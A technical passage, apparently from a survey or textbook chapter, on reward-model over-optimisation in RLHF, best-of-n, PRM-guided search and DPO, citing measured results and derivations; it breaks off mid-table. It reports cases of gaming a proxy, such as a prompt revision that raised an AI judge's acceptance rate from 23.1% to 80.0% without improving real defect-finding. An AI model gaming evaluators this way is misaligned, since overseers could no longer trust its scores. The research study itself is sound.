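Decision analysts call this lag the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all truly worth zero and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

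Selection on a reward model's errors can be detected without access to the true reward. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models of the same design on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used the first model to pick the best of up to 256 responses and scored the chosen response with both. The gap between the two scores widened as the number of responses grew, because the second model did not share the first one's sampling errors. The gap understates the problem because it excludes any errors the two models shared. It was much smaller for a reward model with only 14 fitted coefficients, which combined a language model's ratings of features such as relevance and readability.

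In some cases, almost all of the gain in the proxy score comes from error in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a prompt revision that raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

Gao and colleagues prove the formula for $\mathbb{E}[\text{truth} \mid \text{proxy}]$ and point out that if Gaussian noise were the only problem, the true reward would rise whenever the proxy did. In their experiments the true reward fell, so the decline must have another cause.

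### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth for validation. Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters. They optimised against the proxies by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO.

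With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold reward with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that take different values for the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By these formulas, best-of-$n$ has lost its whole gain by the time the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the multiple is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

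Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. The second can't hold for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. The first has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the rewards for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold reward of 0.55.

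Several factors changed the size of the effect:

- **Reward model size.** Larger proxies led to a higher peak and a slower decline. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy size and $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased.
- **Number of comparisons.** Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Four passes over the same data did not help, while four times as much data did.
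- **Policy size.** A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold reward. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.
- **Method.** Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain. When plotted against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

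The last result means that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, and these changes add to the divergence.

Gao and colleagues think most of the decline probably occurs because reward models fail on responses unlike their training data, though they did not test this directly. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them.

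If they are right, collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy should help. Suppose developers split a run into $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$, and train a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives a final gold reward higher by $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues present this as a calculation and expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

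The gold reward in these experiments is a model's score, so the results leave out any harm from differences between the labels and what people want.

### The KL coefficient

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. In one experiment, they varied the penalty's coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model that each had 1.2 billion parameters. A larger coefficient made the run settle at a smaller divergence from the initial policy but did not change the gold reward at any given divergence, so its effect was much like stopping early.

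The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence from the reference. Theory predicts this, because the optimum of the KL-regularised objective has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. But the penalty did not measurably raise the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two.

There are two reasons not to generalise this result to all KL penalties. First, Gao and colleagues saw signs that it is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Second, PPO already limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, which slows the drift from the initial one, so even a run with a KL coefficient of zero was restrained. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect restraint appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

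### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come. The trained policy must stay within $K$ nats of a base policy that ignores reward. Its gain in expected true reward then satisfies

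$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit involving $K$ applies to any policy that moves $K$ nats when rewards are Gaussian, and a later section derives it. The limit involving $M$ comes from counting the different responses that the comparisons cover. There are at most $2M$, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest of about $2pM$ Gaussian values, and the expected maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

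Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this limit. Their construction takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, which is enough to rank them. When $K$ and $M$ are both large, the gain is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

Because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the two expressions differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. The same result holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, although it may require more comparisons.

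In this model, the useful KL budget grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 extra nats. Returns to data diminish quickly. If $p$ is 0.01, using 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) less than doubles the data limit on the gain, from $2.3\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed model. They recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached as they increased optimisation, by best-of-$n$ or by "tilting", which reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward. Finally, they fitted $a + b f(M)$ to the peak gains for several functions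 $f$. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) in four of their ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

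The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker, because $\log M$ fits almost as well in several settings and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two functions are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ plotted against $\log M$ departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise. However, tests on the two larger proxies with noiseless labels favour $\sqrt{\log M}$.

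Other features of the design limit what the fits can establish:

- The fits concern the peak gain as $M$ varies, so they don't test the predicted switch between a limit set by $K$ and one set by $M$.
- Each peak is the best point as judged by the gold reward, which a developer would not have.
- Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset had 2 prompts and the largest had 1,000. The gains may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.
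- Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. Every response they scored was an ordinary sample from the fixed model, while a trained policy can come to write responses that the fixed model would almost never produce.

The true rewards were not exactly Gaussian either. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions were skewed towards low scores. The formula still fitted well, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption.

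### Calibration and the cause of a decline

One step in the proof by Aouad and colleagues bears on why the true reward falls at all. Suppose the proxy is the posterior mean, which is the expected true reward of a response given the comparison data,

$$\hat{r}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r(y) \mid \text{data}].$$

Then any policy chosen on the basis of the data satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat{r}(y)],$$

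because the policy has no information about the rewards beyond what the data contain, and $\hat{r}$ already takes all of that into account.

With such a proxy, any increase in expected proxy reward raises expected true reward by the same amount. A looser KL limit gives the optimiser more policies to choose from, so the highest achievable proxy reward can't fall, and neither can the expected true reward of the policy that achieves it. The gain levels off once the optimiser has used all the information in the data. Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget larger than the data can support risks over-optimisation, but with the proxy in their own proof, the extra budget brings no gain and does no harm.

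A decline therefore points to a miscalibrated proxy, one whose scores differ from the expected true reward given the data. The equality is an average over all the true rewards and datasets that the prior allows, so even a perfectly calibrated proxy can give misleading scores if its dataset is unlucky. Luck is a poor explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, because they recurred across proxies of many sizes. Their proxies were networks fitted to make the observed choices likely, which does not ensure that the scores are posterior means.

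Miscalibration that does not change the ranking of responses is harmless, as is a constant offset. In the Gaussian example, the posterior mean is half the proxy reward, and halving every score would not change which response scores highest.

Noise that is larger for some responses than for others is enough to change the ranking and cause true reward to decline. Suppose 99% of responses resemble the preference data and have scores whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other 1% are unfamiliar and have noise with a standard deviation of 2. In both groups, the noise is Gaussian and independent with a mean of 0, and the true reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

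| Proxy reward | Share of unfamiliar responses at this score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 7% | 2.27 |
| 4 | 38% | 2.29 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.30 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 1.21 |

The expected true reward rises with the score up to a score of about 3. Beyond 4, most responses are unfamiliar ones whose scores are high by chance, and the expected true reward drops by almost half. This happens even though the scores are not biased for or against either group. The posterior mean of the true reward would be 0.8 times the score for a familiar response and 0.2 times the score for an unfamiliar one. It would rank a familiar response with a score of 3 above an unfamiliar one with a score of 6, and optimising it would not reduce the expected true reward.

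This example is consistent with the explanation that Gao and colleagues prefer, since the trouble comes from responses unlike the preference data. It escapes their Gaussian result because a mixture of two noise levels has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. (A later section covers heavy-tailed errors, and another covers ensembles, which try to detect where the noise is large.)

### Policies trained against learned judges

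Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and pick the better one. The gold reward was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the proxy judge chose between them, and a DPO update followed.

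One study compared two kinds of proxy judge. One kind wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and learned by reinforcement learning. The other gave only a verdict and learned from labelled examples. When a policy with 4 billion parameters was trained against a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had at that stage. The ratings are Elo scores, calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons. On the usual scale, a lead of 302 points, the size of the fall, means winning about 85% of the time.

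Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which judges would be good to train against. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did on pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Within a single training run of a reasoning judge, an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. A shift in distribution would explain this, because people wrote the test stories, while the policy wrote the stories judged during its training.

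Larger judges raised the peak gold rating, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the peak was 1,488 for a 4-billion judge, 1,549 for an 8-billion one and 1,719 for a 14-billion one. (These ratings come from a larger pool of competitors, so they are not comparable with the 803 above.) Larger policies peaked earlier. Against the 4-billion reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion policy at about step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of the run. This is consistent with the finding of Gao and colleagues that policy size hardly affected the location of the peak, because they measured it in KL divergence and a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

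Weaker regularisation gave better results in runs of about 260 steps with a verdict-only judge. The highest gold rating was about 1,122 with $\beta = 0.002$ and under 400 with $\beta = 0.1$. A strong penalty may only slow the policy down in so short a run, and the experiment can't show whether the weakly regularised policy would have declined later.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge depends heavily on the gold judge, which is itself a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the proxies. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model to compare the best policies, those trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. One of these policies began 94% of its stories with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. Few readers would call that good writing, so the gold rating was probably over-optimised too.

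### Search guided by process rewards

Best-of-$n$ selects once, after the responses are complete. A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, so a search can select many times before a solution is complete. In guided beam search, a language model proposes several next steps for each partial solution, the process reward model scores the results, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats. Each round gives the search another chance to keep a partial solution because the reward model overrated it.

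*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses the version of PRM-guided search that keeps only one partial solution at a time. It models each score as the true value plus bounded bias and Gaussian noise. The search fails when a partial solution that can no longer reach the right answer outscores all those that still can.

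The risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the scores have no bias and the only viable candidate leads the dead ends by twice the standard deviation of the noise. A single dead end outscores it 8% of the time, but at least one of 15 does so about 40% of the time. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that some are viable, but also adds dead ends. Because this kind of search can't go back, the risks compound over a long solution. A 2% chance of a fatal choice at each step becomes a 45% chance over 30 steps. Keeping several partial solutions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the search still fails if all the viable ones are discarded.

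Joo and Klabjan compared guided search with best-of-$n$ on four sets of mathematics problems, using two small language models and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. Both methods used the same process reward model. Guided search was less accurate in nine of the 16 comparisons, more accurate in five and tied in two. The table gives accuracy on one set, MATH-500. Its last column gives results for a modified search that Joo and Klabjan propose.

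| Model and budget | Best-of-$n$ | Guided search | Modified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Joo and Klabjan describe the weakness of guided search as over-optimisation, but their results show a lag but no decline. Raising the budget from 16 to 64 made guided search more accurate in all eight cases. The extra selections seem to reduce the benefit of more computation, as selection on independent noise would.

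The modified search subtracts a penalty when the partial solutions it keeps resemble one another. Similar solutions tend to have similar scoring errors, so keeping a varied set makes it less likely that one error will skew the whole search. The modified search was the best or joint best method in 14 of the 16 settings. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17–35% over guided search, but this depends heavily on two competition sets of only 30 problems each, where two or three more correct answers can nearly double a score. On MATH-500 the gain was between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

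They also added noise to the scores on 100 of the MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the accuracy of guided search by 12.7% in relative terms but changed the accuracy of the modified search by only 1.4%. The 12.7% figure is uncertain because the paper gives the accuracy of guided search without added noise as 76% in one place and 71% in another.

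## Over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises in much the same way. Its loss depends on a pair of responses only through the margin, which is the difference between their log-probability changes from the reference policy, scaled by $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy starts at the reference policy, the initial margin is 0 and the initial loss is 0.693 nats. In every row of the following table, the margin is 5 and the loss is 0.0067 nats.

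| Preferred response (nats) | Rejected response (nats) | Effect on the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | −40 | 22,000 times more likely |
| 0 | −50 | No change |
| −10 | −60 | 22,000 times less likely |

These outcomes cannot be distinguished from the loss curve alone. In the last row the loss has fallen by 99%, yet the model has become far less likely to write the preferred answer. How much this matters depends partly on the answer's length. A drop of 10 nats in log-probability, spread over 300 tokens, makes each token only about 3% less likely, but it makes a one-word answer about 22,000 times less likely.

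Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. By their definition it occurs when training lowers the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls too. (The rising denoising errors under Diffusion-DPO are its counterpart for images.)

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the two responses lose must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They tested for both in a very simple setting. Each run used DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, and the second figure reflects the largest drop during training.

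| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went mostly to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had the stranger effect of making it say "Yes". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to competition between training examples or to long responses that share tokens, but neither was present here.

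The cause is how a language model scores tokens. It computes a vector for the text so far and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own. A DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remainder may point in a very different direction from either.

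Suppose each token vector is a single number on a scale from negative to positive, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. No minus Never is +1, so the step goes in the positive direction. A step of size 2 adds 2 to the score of Yes, takes 2 from No and takes 4 from Never. A model that started with 85% on No, 10% on Never and 5% on Yes would end with 24%, 0.4% and 76%. No has gained on Never, as the loss requires, and both have lost to their opposite. (This sketch holds the token vectors fixed. Razin and colleagues let them change too.)

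For longer responses, the theory gives a similarity score based on the model's internal vectors for the two responses. The pairs with the highest scores contributed most to displacement in standard preference datasets. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this.

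Displacement can also be desirable. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good policy should take probability from both. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses described by two features, where the second response lies halfway between the others. The printed reward weights seem to be swapped, since they make the best response one that is already in the data. With the weights exchanged, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compare only the first two responses. A model whose scores are linear in the features can extrapolate from this comparison and score the third response higher still. With a uniform starting policy and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the third response 99% of the probability, so both responses in the data lose nearly all of theirs.

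In a simulation with 100 responses, Song and colleagues also found that DPO made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. They then repeated the simulation with 500 responses that had no features in common, so that comparisons between some responses carried no information about the rest. DPO still raised the average probability of responses outside the data, whose rewards could be anything. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how the model generalises, which the loss does not control.

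### Pairs that always get the same label

The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ always falls as the margin $m$ grows, so if one response wins every time a pair appears in the data, no finite margin minimises the loss. The coefficient $\beta$ does not prevent this. The difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability is $m/\beta$, which grows without bound as $m$ does, for any positive $\beta$.

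When people split 70–30 on a pair and the data record that split, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, as calculated earlier. This margin corresponds to 8.5 nats of log-probability when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.85 nats when $\beta = 1$. In this case $\beta$ does limit how far the policy moves, as it is meant to in the derivation of DPO.

Most pairs in real datasets are of the first kind, even when people disagree. Some public datasets have only two responses and one label per prompt (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*). A single label makes the observed preference 100% or 0%, whatever the true preference is.

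Training never makes the margin infinite. The gradient with respect to the margin $m$ has magnitude $\sigma(-m)$, so it shrinks from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If training could adjust the margin directly, reaching 10 would take about 145 times as long as reaching 5. In practice, $\beta$ and the length of the run therefore still affect how far the policy moves, but the policy would keep moving if training continued.

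In principle a reward model has the same problem, since it minimises the same loss. Azar and colleagues, whose argument *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises, replied that fitting a separate reward function regularises the problem in practice. Without it, DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability of beating a response from some fixed policy $\mu$, and maximises

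$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference has a finite reward. The closed form of the KL-regularised optimum still applies, with the win probability as the reward and $\tau$ in place of $\beta$, and it leads to a squared loss for each pair,

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

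With $\tau = 0.1$, the target difference is 5 nats, and going past it raises the loss. If a pair appears many times with a 70–30 split, the targets of +5 and −5 average to 2 nats.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues also ran a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But IPO still constrains only the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If the preferred response loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 15, the 5-nat target is met exactly. Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too.

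DPO with a finite target can do worse than plain DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested a version that stops once the model's predicted preference matches the recorded share of votes. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, this version followed the data so closely that its most likely action was a common one with low reward. Plain DPO, which doesn't stop at that point, put more probability on actions with high reward. Overshooting the KL-regularised optimum can therefore help when that optimum stays close to poor data.

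### Quality curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC

In June 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues published the first broad measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which applies the hinge loss to the margin, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

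For all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. In runs with a small $\beta$, which allows more movement, quality peaked after about 25% of one pass through the data and then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. No pair had appeared twice by that point, so repeated passes over the data can't explain why the decline began.

The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The larger models did better. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC at the same $\beta$, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. These models were small even at the time, and Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether the trend continued in larger ones.

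Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

More worrying for a developer, the training statistics were nearly useless as a guide to quality. Among models of the same size, neither lower loss nor higher accuracy at ranking the preference pairs was associated with a better win rate. The decline persisted when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, so it was not only due to models learning to write longer summaries.

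They also offer a reason not to be alarmed when preferred responses become less likely. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before running DPO. If those responses are then typical of the reference policy, their average change in log-probability is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

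which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. Displacement would then accompany all learning, good or bad. The measurements fit this, because win rates first rose and then fell as the preferred responses became less likely. Song and colleagues doubt the premise, since it is more natural for the reference policy to have produced both responses in a pair, not just the preferred ones.

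*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land et al., October 2024) reported much the same for two larger models, Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A reward model scored their open-ended answers against those of models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither a higher likelihood for preferred responses nor a wider gap between preferred and rejected ones reliably improved the score. The best models had intermediate values of both. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, large gaps began to hurt DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through a single pass over the data.

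Models that assigned a lower likelihood to the preferred responses tended to produce more varied output, which helped up to a point, while those that assigned a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better on two question-answering tests. How far training should lower that likelihood may therefore depend on what the model is for.

Shi and colleagues also found a possible warning sign that can be measured without a judge. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them) rose at first and then fell, often turning at about the same time as the quality score. This is probably because the preferred response's tokens start out more likely than the alternatives, so lowering their probability at first evens out the distribution. Eventually they become less likely than the alternatives, and the model puts more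 probability on other tokens that people may not want. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was that the ten most likely tokens together lost probability to the thousands below them. A developer can monitor both signs, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and the quality score is itself a surrogate.

### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

DPO replaces the two-stage method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and DPO's derivation gives both methods the same optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (May 2026) that this holds only if the reference policy is good enough.

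Let $\delta(\pi) = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy is more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one. The closed form of the RLHF optimum gives

$$\delta(\pi^*) = \delta(\pi_{\rm ref}) + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the preferred response is one point better and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum shifts the log-probability ratio 10 nats in its favour. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 15 nats, the optimal policy still favours it by 5 nats, which makes it about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. The DPO loss still improves, because the margin rises from 0 to +1. Yang and colleagues call the region between $\delta(\pi_{\rm ref})$ and zero the undesirable solution space.

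The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that RLHF and DPO have different optima. The policy that favours the dispreferred response by 5 nats is RLHF's own optimum, as Yang and colleagues concede. It is also DPO's optimum if the data record the 73–27 split that a one-point lead implies, because the DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of exactly 1. No step in the derivation of DPO needs $\delta(\pi^*)$ to be positive. The example does show that both methods reward improvement over the reference policy, and that improving on a bad reference may not be enough.

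They also argue that DPO can get stuck in this region because its gradient shrinks as $\delta(\pi)$ approaches zero. With the numbers above, the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 at zero, which is too small a drop to stop training. DPO could get stuck if the reference policy favoured the dispreferred response by 100 nats, since the gradient at zero would then be about 0.00005.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They identify the DPO loss as a surrogate for how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability, relative to the other response, than the reference policy does. The calibration bound for the logistic loss applies to this quantity. Raising the preferred response's relative probability does not necessarily make it the likelier of the two, and both responses can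 still lose probability.

Their main result concerns an error that a larger model cannot remove. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The ordering is consistent, but if each response has a single score, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures imply that A beats C 98.8% of the time. Any such model must therefore get at least one of the three figures wrong. This limit applies both to DPO and to RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

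Hu and colleagues identify another difficulty. Suppose people split 70–30 between two answers to a prompt, and the reference policy already splits the same way. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum sharpens this to 84–16, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the preferred answer more than 99.9%. If the aim is to reflect people's preferences in proportion, the reference policy was already perfect and training made it worse. The same coefficient applies to every prompt, and Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that a broad family of losses including DPO and IPO can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference is weak without harming it on some where the reference is ideal.

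DPO and RLHF differ in at least three situations. When every label for a pair agrees, DPO has no finite optimum, while RLHF with a bounded reward model does. When something limits training, such as early stopping or weight decay, substituting the policy for the reward is no longer strictly valid, as Hu and colleagues also prove. The methods can also behave very differently on responses missing from the data.

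### The regret bound and coverage

The true regret of a DPO policy $\hat\pi$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, its shortfall on the KL-regularised objective with the true reward $r^*$. Song and colleagues bound this regret for data sampled from the reference policy. Let $\hat r = \beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ be the policy's implicit reward, and let $e = r^* - \hat r$ be its error.

1. The policy $\hat\pi$ is the best possible one for the reward $\hat r$, so $\pi^*$ can't beat it on that reward.
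2. Switching from $\hat r$ to $r^*$ changes each policy's objective by its average error, and the KL terms cancel. The regret is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[e(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\hat\pi}[e(y')]$.
3. This is the average of $e(y) - e(y')$, which can't exceed the root of its mean square.
4. The data reveal the errors only for responses from the reference policy. Replacing $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ with $\pi_{\rm ref}$ multiplies the mean square by at most $C$ each time, where $C$ is the largest ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's.

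The result is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error in the difference in reward between two responses drawn from the reference policy. This is an upper bound on a true loss, like the bounds in earlier sections, and $C$ determines how loose it is.

Step 4 needs coverage of both $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, so the single-policy coefficient, which measures coverage of $\pi^*$ alone, is not enough. Nobody knows in advance which policy DPO will return, so $C$ must be the all-policy coefficient, the largest ratio over all policies that training might return.

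An example with three responses shows how much this can reduce the true reward. The responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. A developer samples 100 pairs, and the third response doesn't appear in any of them, which happens 82% of the time. Suppose DPO with $\beta = 1$ learns the reward difference between the first two responses exactly. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of these two responses' probabilities, so it is the same for all of the following policies.

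| Probabilities | Expected true reward | True regret | Bound $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
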